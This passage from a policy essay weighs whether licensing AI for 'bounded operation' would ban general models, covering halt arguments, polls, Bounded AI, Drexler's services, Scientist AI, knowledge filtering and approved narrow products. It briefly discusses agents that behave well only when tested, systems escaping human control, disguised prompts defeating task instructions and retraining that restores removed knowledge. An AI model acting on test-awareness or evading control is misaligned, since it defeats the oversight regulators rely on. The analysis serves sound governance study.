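This argument does not justify a ban, however. Khlaaf began with a similar difficulty and concluded that assessors should examine each intended use separately, which would still allow approved products to run on general models. Anyone who wanted to prohibit the models too would have to show that the harm from their untested uses outweighs the benefit of the useful ones. Gebru and Torres were addressing researchers, who can choose better projects before anyone settles that question.

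Cohen, Kolt and Bengio, who worry about losing control of AI, argued in *Science* in 2024 that governance should address AI systems that "cannot be safely tested". A very capable agent might do damage during the test, or behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. A precise task description would not solve either problem. This argument supports stopping the most capable agents but gives little reason to stop a weak general chatbot, which Gebru and Torres would also prefer researchers not to build.

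### The case for an intended halt

If no company can show that its next general model is bounded, supporters of a halt think the regulator should refuse every application. In their view, the rule would be working as intended, because it would keep companies from building something that nobody knows how to make safe.

This argument puts the burden of proof on developers. There are good reasons to do so. Developers know the most about their systems and profit from them, and if regulators had to prove danger, a company could benefit from not looking for it. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre compares AI with aircraft and medicines, which governments also regulate before the public uses them. But a drug company can meet its burden by running clinical trials, and regulators approve many of the drugs that do well in them. Nobody has an equivalent trial for a general model, so in practice whoever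 assigns the burden also decides the outcome. Supporters of a halt therefore need to show that the possible harm is large enough to justify refusing everyone. They have a much better case for autonomous systems that might escape human control than for the kind of chatbot people have used for years without a catastrophe.

Aguirre also makes a serious argument for requiring a decision on a system's safety before training. Once a company has spent heavily on a system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. He calls it "a dangerous road" to build systems first and then decide whether they are deeply unsafe.

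The case also depends on what delay costs. Let p be the chance of a permanent catastrophe if companies go ahead now, and q the chance if they wait T years. If a catastrophe would cost L and each year of delay costs c, waiting is better when

(p − q) × L > c × T.

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 1,000 years of AI's benefits, and that waiting ten years would reduce its chance from 5% to 3%. Waiting would then save an expected 20 years of benefits and give up ten. If it reduced the chance only to 4.5%, it would save five years and still give up ten. A high risk today therefore justifies a halt only if people use the time to make AI safer, which is the purpose of the last phase of *A Narrow Path*. A halt that also stopped researchers from learning how to bound general systems might achieve very little.

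Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and says "this is a real cost". He argues that humanity can always build AGI later, when it can do so safely, and that "almost everyone" will still benefit, whereas a catastrophe may be permanent. The word "almost" matters because people who die of a disease during the wait will not benefit from a later cure.

Opponents of regulation think the losses would start much sooner. As the AI Policy Institute summarises their view, AI is already speeding up drug discovery, giving more people access to legal and medical expertise, and helping small businesses do what only large firms once could. They fear that premature rules would sacrifice these gains and give China an advantage. Most of the gains come from existing AI, so they are a strong argument against stopping all general-purpose AI but a much weaker one against stopping superintelligence.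 The size of the loss depends on how much of AI's value requires generality, and a halt in one country may only move the work to another.

The case for an intended halt is strong for systems that are general, expert and highly autonomous, provided that researchers use the delay well. It is weak for general assistants no more capable than those people already use.

### Should a ban be called a ban?

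Even people who favour a halt might object to achieving it through a licence that nobody can get. Legislators could then stop a technology without justifying to voters what would be lost. Companies would waste money on hopeless applications, and the regulator would have to pretend to judge each one on its merits. Legislators who want a ban should propose one and vote on it.

Advocates can answer that they have been open about their aims. One of Aguirre's chapters is called "How to not build AGI", and Sanders and Casar put the word "ban" in the title of their bill. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who introduced the debate and thanked ControlAI for its support, said he was "no Luddite" but wanted superintelligence to proceed only if it was safe and controllable. Lord Tarassenko replied that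 a moratorium would be unenforceable and asked for a consultation on regulating general AI instead. Lord Stevenson wanted the government to confirm that it had no plan to suppress superintelligence. He also teased Hunt for hiding the debate's real purpose behind "a rather confusing title", though the title explicitly mentioned a moratorium.

Advocates can also say that "ban" is misleading for a rule that ends once someone produces the required evidence. This argument is fair only if the rule states what evidence would be enough.

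The advocates have been much less open about systems below superintelligence. ControlAI's safety-case rule could well halt the next general assistant, which Hunt was not asking the Lords to do. If ControlAI wants this result, it should argue for it separately and address the downsides. If not, it should write an exemption for systems that are clearly far from superintelligence, or say plainly that it will accept evidence about safeguards.

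### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls find much more support for stopping superhuman AI than for stopping AI in general, though answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in late September and early October 2025, in which 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. For expert-level AI the figure was 57%, with 17% choosing never and 40% wanting to wait for proof. Only 5% wanted companies to develop either kind as quickly as possible.

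Bryson Gillette's full polling report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points and the definitions that respondents read. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that work towards difficult goals and match skilled professionals at many kinds of work. Superhuman AI meant systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The expert-level definition is close to Aguirre's triple intersection, so the poll measures support for his gate fairly directly, but it doesn't measure support for banning a passive chatbot. The report also found that 83% of respondents considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

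The Future of Life Institute campaigns on this issue, and its survey let people support several policies at once: 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. The AI Policy Institute instead asked people to choose between policies. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe, to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on such systems by 66% to 21%. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

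These answers conflict less than they seem to. The statement about smarter-than-human AI included no drawbacks, and people tend to agree with such statements. It was also about more advanced systems than the proposed ban, which would have applied to anything more powerful than the models of June 2026. Most voters seem to want companies to keep developing AI under strict rules, with a firm stop before they lose control of it.

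Other polls fit this reading. In a nationally representative 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appears to show more support for a ban, but that poll came out on 10 September, almost two weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill with a changed definition of superintelligence, so it did not measure voters' views of the final text.

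The AI Policy Institute offered voters the option of standards with guardrails that would keep AI from evading human control. If nobody knows how to build such guardrails, a bounded-operation requirement becomes a ban. Voters who chose standards over a ban did not have to say what they would want in that case.

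## Can a system be bounded and still be general?

Critics who say no general assistant could meet a bounded-operation requirement are usually thinking of today's design, in which one large model learns from text about everything and responds to whatever a user asks. Some researchers think systems designed differently could do much of the same work within limits. Convergence Analysis, a research group, would confine each system's abilities and effects to one domain. Eric Drexler, an engineer, would limit each system to a task and get generality by having many of them. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, would let a system know about everything but give it no goals.

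### The gap between useful and catastrophic

*Bounded AI might be viable*, an early 2025 post from Convergence Analysis, describes a space with one dimension for each ability an AI system might have, so that every system is a point in it. Systems in one region of this space have the combinations of abilities they would need to affect the world without limit and without anyone being able to stop them. Below that region, there may be a threshold above which a system is capable enough to deliver much of what people hope to get from superintelligence. The post calls the gap between this threshold and the dangerous region the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities".

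Systems in the gap would have very uneven abilities. One of the post's examples is a laboratory assistant that reads the research literature, picks possible drugs and tests them on cells or lab-grown tissue. It needs to be good at chemistry and designing experiments, but it must not be good at modelling human psychology or know enough about computers to copy itself out of the laboratory.

The proposal depends on a conjecture that systems in this gap could safely supply the key benefits of superintelligence. The post gives reasons for optimism but no proof, and it lists the gap's existence as an open question. The gap might not exist if the most valuable work required broad abilities and a lot of independence, because a system might then become dangerous before it became useful enough.

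Nobody can measure exactly where a system sits in this space, so the post adds a second protection, which is that people must be able to interrupt the system. The developer writes a specification with four entries, covering how far the system's effects could go and whether people could stop them, both inside its domain and outside it. For the laboratory assistant, the entries might read:

| | How far could the effects go? | Could people stop them in time? |
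|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | It could damage equipment or make a harmful compound | A reviewer checks every experiment before it runs |
| Outside the laboratory | It cannot copy itself elsewhere and is poor at persuading people | Animal and human trials come before any drug reaches the public |

A system counts as Bounded AI if these entries are enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The bounds outside the domain should be tighter, because people have less control there. If the developer is unsure how far the effects could go, interruption has to be more reliable.

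The post calls a domain high-risk if the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage. Examples include self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy. It would allow AI in these domains with stronger safeguards. It would rule out AI only where the possible damage is large and people understand too little to set bounds, such as in automating AI safety research. Even there, it would allow AI to do subtasks that people can reliably check.

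Another of its examples is an AI software engineer, which must be able to write software but must lack the "ability to deliberately introduce backdoors and vulnerabilities". Anyone who knows how to avoid a security flaw also knows how to include one, so it is hard to see how a developer could remove the ability to include flaws and keep the ability to avoid them. Reviewers could check the code for flaws, but that would bound only the code, and the model would still have the ability.

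The post was optimistic partly because language models were weak in early 2025. It agreed with a claim that they had not "done anything important yet", and noted that companies had to do a lot of work to fit a model into a new job. Both points are out of date now that AI systems do a substantial part of Anthropic's research and development. Models also failed in odd ways. OpenAI's o1 answered PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally, and its Deep Research tool failed to add four-digit numbers. These failures were never good evidence of safety, because a system that loses at noughts and crosses may still be able to hack. The post said that developers were getting some limits on their models' abilities without trying, and warned that this might change. Developers would now have to create those limits deliberately.

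Under this proposal, a user would have several excellent specialists and one modest generalist. The example closest to a general assistant works inside a computer's operating system, where it tidies folders, fixes formatting and deals with minor faults, with more checks for riskier tasks. The post suggests that governments could require a specification for each high-risk application, which would in effect be a bounded-operation requirement. A regulator could test the specification's entries on interruption by trying to interrupt the system. Checking the entries on forbidden abilities would be much harder, because the developer would again have to prove that a model cannot do something.

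### A general range from many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a model in which general intelligence comes from a large collection of systems. Each system provides a service, delivering a limited result for a particular task with limited resources and in limited time. Drexler's main example is translation, where the system takes in text, produces text, and the task ends.

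The bound applies only to the system's task, so its knowledge can be broad. A translation system works better with knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and Drexler would let it learn as much as possible about all of them. He argues that if engineers optimise the system for both quality and efficiency, it will use this knowledge only to translate, because any other computation would be wasted. So in his view even superhuman knowledge need not lead to strategic behaviour.

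Generality comes from combining services. Some services divide a complex job among others and coordinate the results, and some develop new services when people need them. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler explained that "Comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services serves the same purpose as "General" in artificial general intelligence, without implying a single agent. Agents would exist as products for particular jobs. A user might type a request into one box, as with a chatbot, and a coordinating service would send each part to a specialist. If no suitable specialist existed, a development service could build one.

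This design would give a regulator a lot to inspect. Drexler accepts that people may never understand how the components work inside, but engineers can still decide how much computing power each one gets, which other systems it can communicate with and whether it can change after release. An inspector can check all of these from the outside, as with the chess program. Developers can also test a fixed, single-purpose product far more thoroughly before release than a system that keeps modifying itself.

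Drexler's design has held up less well in one respect, because companies now often build single-purpose services on general language models and keep them to their task with written instructions. In tests by Lei and colleagues, disguised questions easily defeated such instructions. A translator built from scratch only to translate might be much harder to divert, but the broader its knowledge, the more a thief could do by retraining it. Drexler's task bound therefore works well in a rule about products but poorly in a rule about what models can do.

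Drexler's proposal also faces a legal problem. He expects AI systems to automate AI research, and thinks basic research could be safe with relatively little human guidance, but ControlAI's plan and both 2026 bills restrict such automation. A country could still have Drexler's services under the British bill if people approved the aims, designs and methods for each new one. It would take longer to build up a general range of services, and a user with a rare request might have to wait for someone to build the specialist service.

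### A predictor with no goals of its own

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. Its two main parts generate theories that could explain the data, then use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain the answers are. The proposed uses are helping scientists, checking AI agents' actions before they happen, and helping to build smarter AI more safely.

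Bengio founded a non-profit called LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can act on the world. Scientist AI limits goal-directedness and affordances but not intelligence. It therefore bounds the system's agency, whereas a conventional task bound would restrict the subjects the system could deal with.

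*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this would work. A processing step separates facts from claims in the training data. For example, an article saying that a drug is safe becomes a statement that a certain author made this claim on a certain date, and the system has to estimate whether the drug is safe. The aim is for the system to explain why people write what they write, instead of learning to imitate them and picking up their wish to persuade others or protect themselves.

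Training rewards the predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data. It gets no feedback on what happens after it gives an answer, so it never learns that some answers lead to results its trainers like. Ordinary code outside the predictor handles tools and searches. Before releasing an answer, this code uses the predictor to estimate how likely the release is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

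The paper proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the share of dangerous predictors in the group where that share is largest, counting predictors as they would occur before training. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply the share within a group. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny, because serious harm would take many false answers that all fit together, and that C should be small, because nothing in training rewards harm or any other real-world result. The proof depends on these two assumptions, which LawZero has proposed experiments to test.

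The paper also specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, hostile inputs or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Misuse matters most for licensing. If someone asked which mutation would make a virus spread faster, an honest predictor would give its best estimate unless the safeguard withheld it. Scientist AI might therefore satisfy a regulator worried about systems with hidden goals, but it would need separate evidence to pass a deny-list rule against helping with biological weapons.

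A user would have a general adviser, much like the passive systems that Aguirre would still allow, but not an assistant that books flights or runs a software project. A regulator could check much of the design by using training code and records to see whether the system ever received feedback about consequences, but could not determine C or R from any record.

So far, LawZero has published theory and early research, and has no product. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin (2026) reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what it would eventually sell. Its immediate goal was a safeguard that companies could attach to existing models, and a vice-president said that "maybe" it would end with an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. LawZero (2026) reports that the chip company NVIDIA has donated computing for training and evaluating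 the core components. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* from November 2026.

### When people combine the parts

Suppose a regulator licenses three services. One finds security flaws so that companies can fix them, another writes programs to order, and a third breaks large projects into steps and hands them out. Each keeps to its declared task, but someone could connect them and ask the third to organise an attack. The combination would be much like the autonomous hacking system the rule was supposed to prevent.

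This objection applies to all three designs. Drexler wants people to combine services, and his list of risks includes making dangerous agents easier to develop and giving bad actors more power. Bengio and colleagues prove their result for a single predictor and leave open whether it holds when several interact. *Bounded AI might be viable* points out that a model can gain abilities as part of a larger system, and that the larger system's abilities are the ones that matter.

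A regulator could also license combinations of services, but there are too many to test. Twenty services can form more than a million groups of two or more. An allow-list for connections would be more practical, so that the flaw-finding service could send reports only to the owner of the code. Inspectors could check this because connections pass through accounts and interfaces that engineers control.

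Controlling the connections between services works less well when a member of the public makes the connection. Anyone can copy text from one window into another, and no licence on either service will prevent it. But copying every message by hand is slow, and a service can limit how many requests it accepts from each customer. The objection is therefore very strong against a rule that approves each service and then lets customers connect them automatically, but weaker against a rule that also controls the connections. Controlling the connections would, however, remove some of the convenience that makes a general assistant attractive.

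### Why tools tend to become agents

The idea of giving AI knowledge without independence predates all of these proposals. Holden Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and shows it to the driver. He described an agent as also calculating the best action, and differing only in that it carries the action out instead of displaying it.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, was among those who objected that AI systems built as tools would not stay tools. *Bounded AI might be viable* summarises the objections as three pressures. Agents are more useful than systems that only give advice, so developers have a reason to break the rules. Developers who don't break them can still exploit vague wording, for example by having a person approve a hundred actions with one click. And a sufficiently capable system with a goal may have reason to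 become more like an agent, because acting is often the best way to achieve the goal.

Events have mostly supported the first of these. By February 2025, Bengio and colleagues were describing generalist agents as the leading companies' main direction. Even LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its safety case does not cover larger agents built on the predictor, and that LawZero is now researching such extensions.

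Drexler replies that people want results, and that a collection of services can supply them without a single self-directed agent in charge. Convergence Analysis would allow agents but confine each to a domain. Both approaches would reduce the pressure, since customers would still get work done for them.

The objection is also more damaging to a voluntary design than to a law. If companies would choose agents whenever they could, that is a reason to adopt and enforce a rule, just as governments limit fishing because fishers would otherwise catch too much. Vague wording is the more serious problem for legislators. To limit agency, they have to specify how many steps a system may take before a person approves the next one, and whether that person must understand what they are approving. The British bill's test of "material autonomy" is a reasonable start, but it covers only AI research.

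### Taking a subject out of a general model

Another way to bound a general model is to leave it general and remove the knowledge that a deny-list forbids. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI described this approach in 2024 and said nobody had done it. Several groups have since tried it on small models, with better results than one might expect.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to produce language models that knew no medicine but were otherwise normal. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject because their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were too small to have much dangerous ability to remove. They built a program to identify the medical tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. In the most effective version of the method, they replaced each medical token with a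 blank marker, and the model learned from the rest.

The largest filtered model predicted medical text so badly that an ordinary model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Removing whole documents instead was less effective, since an ordinary model then needed about one-thirtieth of the computation. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. One generated the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not noticeably drop, except for a slight decline in biology, the subject closest to medicine. Filtering also worked better on larger models.

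The obvious attack is to retrain the model on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford tried this on a filtered model and on one treated with a leading "unlearning" method, which is meant to make a finished model forget. The filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned one to catch up with an ordinary model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training that pushed a one-billion-parameter model away from medical knowledge. Catching up then took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone.

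In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put the knowledge of each sensitive subject in a part of the model that the developer can switch off. They gave an 800-million-parameter model a shared core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the training text was about virology, the virology module always learned from it, but the core learned from it only half the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collected in the module. Switching the modules on or off gives 16 versions of the model from one training run, and a company could offer a version with the virology module on only to approved laboratories.

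Roland and colleagues' method worked about as well as training a separate filtered model for each subject, at a fifth of the cost, and better than filtering when half the training text had no labels. They measured how much of a removed subject remained by finding how far through training an ordinary model performed equally well on it. With half the labels missing, that point was 60% of the way through training for their method and 85% for filtering. The 60% figure is well above zero partly because a model that knows English can predict much of any English text. Performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew, up to the largest size tested, five billion parameters.

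These results are progress for anyone hoping to comply with a deny-list rule. A regulator could license a model only if its score on a specialist exam is close to what guessing would produce, and a general model could meet that standard. Filtering also helps with the earliest deadline in ControlAI's proposals, because a developer can show what is in the training data before training begins. The module method suits a rule that restricts only release, since a company could release a model without its virology module. The company would still have the module, so the method would not satisfy a law like the American bill that also bans possession.

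None of the experiments proves that an ability is absent. Models can learn from very little data, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Retraining can also add knowledge that was left out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who retrained Evo 2, a biology model, on the viral genomes missing from its training data and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. An assistant with web access could look up what it had never learned. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether their results hold for the largest models, or after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

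The method suits some items on a deny-list much better than others. Virology and nuclear physics have their own journals and vocabulary, so a filter can find most of the relevant text. But the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons, and Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when subjects overlap heavily. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the resulting choice between missing some dangerous material and discarding some that is useful. Hacking is harder to remove because it draws on ordinary programming, and a company that removed programming would lose one of its assistant's main uses. Deception is harder still, because it has no literature of its own to filter and a model that had never read about people lying would understand very little of what people write.

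## Can regulators license bounded uses of a general model?

If nobody can prove what a general model is unable to do, a regulator could license particular uses of the model instead of the model itself. Khlaaf recommended this approach to assessment, and ControlAI's application licence partly follows it. Regulators in England and the United States have already allowed three narrow products built on generative AI: one drafts debt claims, one renews prescriptions and one helps patients manage their insulin. None of these approvals depended on listing everything the underlying model could do.

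### Small debts in England

The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law in May 2025. LegalTechTalk's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*, a reprint of the regulator's announcement, describes it as the first firm to offer regulated legal services purely through AI. According to the law firm Dechert, Garfield uses a large language model and takes businesses through the small claims court, up to trial, to recover unpaid debts. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* gives the limit on these claims as £10,000. New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025) reported that Garfield acts only for claimants, charges £2 per letter, and can draft claim forms, settlement letters and replies to documents.

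The task is narrow, but its inputs are fairly open because a debtor can write back with anything. The regulator relied on other limits. The system cannot suggest case law, because language models tend to invent precedents, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work, and Irish Legal News' *England* notes that every regulated firm must carry insurance.

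Accountability and insurance help explain how a regulator could approve the firm without knowing exactly how often the system makes mistakes. If Garfield drafts a bad claim, the client might lose £10,000 and some costs, which an insurer can repay. A regulator can accept an uncertain failure rate when the worst loss is small and money can compensate for it. The same reasoning would not justify approving a product that might help someone start an epidemic.

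### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can eventually act without a doctor approving each decision. Doctronic, a company whose free chatbot answers health questions, has offered AI prescription renewals there since January 2026. Only licensed professionals may normally prescribe, so the state agreed not to enforce some of its rules against the company for 12 months, as long as the company follows a contract. They signed the contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), in October 2025. It is closer to a bounded-operation requirement than most proposals campaigners have written.

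The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an attached list of about 190, which range from ibuprofen to blood thinners such as apixaban. It may not start a treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company had left out all injectable drugs for safety. The waiver does not cover anything else on Doctronic's website, so the general health chatbot remains subject to ordinary law.

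The contract also specifies the main inputs. A patient has to prove their identity and photograph the label or pill bottle. The system looks up the prescription in a national database, and the AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or the case is complicated, a doctor takes over. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

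Doctors check less as the trial goes on. The last column of this table applies the rule of three to a hypothetical clean record, assuming that each patient gets one renewal and the doctors notice every serious error.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors | Error rate that a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Above about 1 in 83 |
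| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Above about 1 in 417, counting both phases |
| Three | Everyone after that | A sample of 5–10% each month | Depends on how many patients use it |

These are weak guarantees for a drug that could cause a fatal bleed, though a human prescriber doesn't have to prove a lower rate before getting a licence. Doctronic must also report monthly how many requests the AI accepted and refused and how often doctors agreed. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

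Fierce Healthcare also reported results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Either the first doctor or a second one agreed with 97%. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was right in 69% of cases and too cautious in the rest.

The sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic, so these figures need outside confirmation, which the state has started to seek. They are also slightly less reassuring than they look. The first doctors objected to about 9% of the recommended renewals, and in about 3% the second doctor didn't overrule the objection. Roughly a third of the objections therefore stood, which suggests that they were more than random differences between doctors. In phase three, no doctor would see most renewals of this kind before they reached patients.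 However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's update about three months into the trial, reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk".

Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the agreement rates came from the cautious version, so a looser version would need its own test.

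Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to manipulate the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and said that "hard stops" prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. A limit like this is much firmer than an instruction to a chatbot. A renewal consists of a few fields, such as a drug, a dose and a number of days, so ordinary code can check the drug against a list even if a user has manipulated the model. A list can't be used to check whether the drug still suits the patient, because that requires judgement.

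### Who should have been asked

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the trial at once. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the trial already met the normal standard of care because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a fair answer about phase one, but it didn't address the board's concern about later phases, when doctors would stop approving renewals in advance.

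They also disagreed about inputs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the system should be required to see the health record kept by the patient's ordinary doctor. An input bound usually makes a system easier to check, but a tight one here could make it less safe, because a patient may forget a kidney problem that is in the record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, later listed better access to records among the improvements to the trial. The state had also removed one drug from the list.

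It is also unclear how federal law applies. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts think it is a medical device, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

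### Insulin, and how the FDA treats language models

The FDA has cleared at least one device of this type, made by the clinical AI company UpDoc. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reported that UpDoc calls it the first medical software with a large language model that talks to patients. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists its permitted use as managing medication for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the copy of the summary on Innolitics, one part of the software holds the conversation, another provides the clinical service, and a healthcare provider directs the insulin treatment.

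UpDoc obtained clearance by showing that its device was substantially equivalent to one already cleared, called d-Nav, so it did not have to meet a new standard for language models. This route depends on a narrow use, because no cleared device is equivalent to a general assistant. UpDoc also obtained a change control plan, which sets out the changes it may make without applying again. The FDA (2025) received the application on 29 September and cleared the device as moderate-risk 85 days later.

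One clearance does not establish a settled policy. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most contain no generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on those that do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA would judge risk on two scales: how far the software goes beyond giving information towards directing people or acting by itself, and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that explains what a blood test measures would score low on both, while software that changed a patient's insulin dose without asking anyone would score high.

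The manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device but not the foundation model, the general model it is built on. The model's developer could voluntarily send the FDA a file about the model, which device makers could cite with permission. That way, small medical companies would not each have to investigate a model they did not train.

In the paper, the FDA also warns that methods designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI, as quoted by Digital Health Insights. A device's intended use may also have uncertain bounds, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The FDA therefore suggested a "competency assessment", closer to how doctors qualify, in which a company would run the device through benchmark tests and then confirm the results in clinical use. The agency also asked whether it could accept more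 uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

The company supplying the model may also update it, so a device that passed every test could later behave differently even though its manufacturer changed nothing. The FDA asked how contracts and technical controls might deal with this, and its paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington warns that formal guidance could still be years away, because the FDA took years to move from a first paper to guidance on other kinds of AI.

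### Licensing some uses or licensing all of them

Practising law, prescribing drugs and selling medical devices all required permission long before language models existed. Garfield, Doctronic and UpDoc needed approval because they wanted to do this kind of work. Rewriting an email or explaining a poem doesn't require a licence, with or without AI.

The strength of the ban objection depends largely on which uses need a licence. If regulators license only uses that are already restricted or especially dangerous, a general assistant can stay on sale for everything else. If every use needs a licence, the rule is a deployment-level allow-list, and no general assistant could comply with it, however quickly the regulator worked. People who recommend "licensing uses" as a compromise should say which they mean. ControlAI's American text does not specify which.

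Licences for restricted work are also easier to enforce because a third party can often refuse unlicensed work. A pharmacist can turn away a prescription from an unapproved AI, and a court can reject a claim filed by one. No third party can do this when a user asks a chatbot for persuasive lies or for code that breaks into a computer.

### The European Union's separate duties

The EU's AI Act applies different rules to models and to uses. It defines a general-purpose model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). A company that supplies such a model must document it, give information to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The documentation must describe the tasks the company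 intends the model to perform. A bounded-operation requirement would also make the company show that the model can do nothing else, which the Act does not require.

Suppliers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold as in ControlAI's training licence.

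The rules for high-risk systems depend mainly on a system's intended purpose, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. The supplier must manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. A business that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on the supplier's duties. The chatbot can remain on sale for other purposes.

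The duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added to the Act last, have applied since August 2025. Those on most high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, in some cases until December 2027.

### Why regulate the use?

Wang and colleagues make the most thorough case for focusing regulation on uses. A general model can rank job applicants, where the worry is discrimination; write children's stories, where it is unsuitable content; draft contracts, where it is confidentiality; and correct code, where it is security flaws. A single rule for the model would have to ignore the details that make each use risky. They argue that it would have to rely on technical properties such as size and computing power, which are easy to measure but poor guides to harm. They call the resulting rules "broad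 in scope, but shallow in substance".

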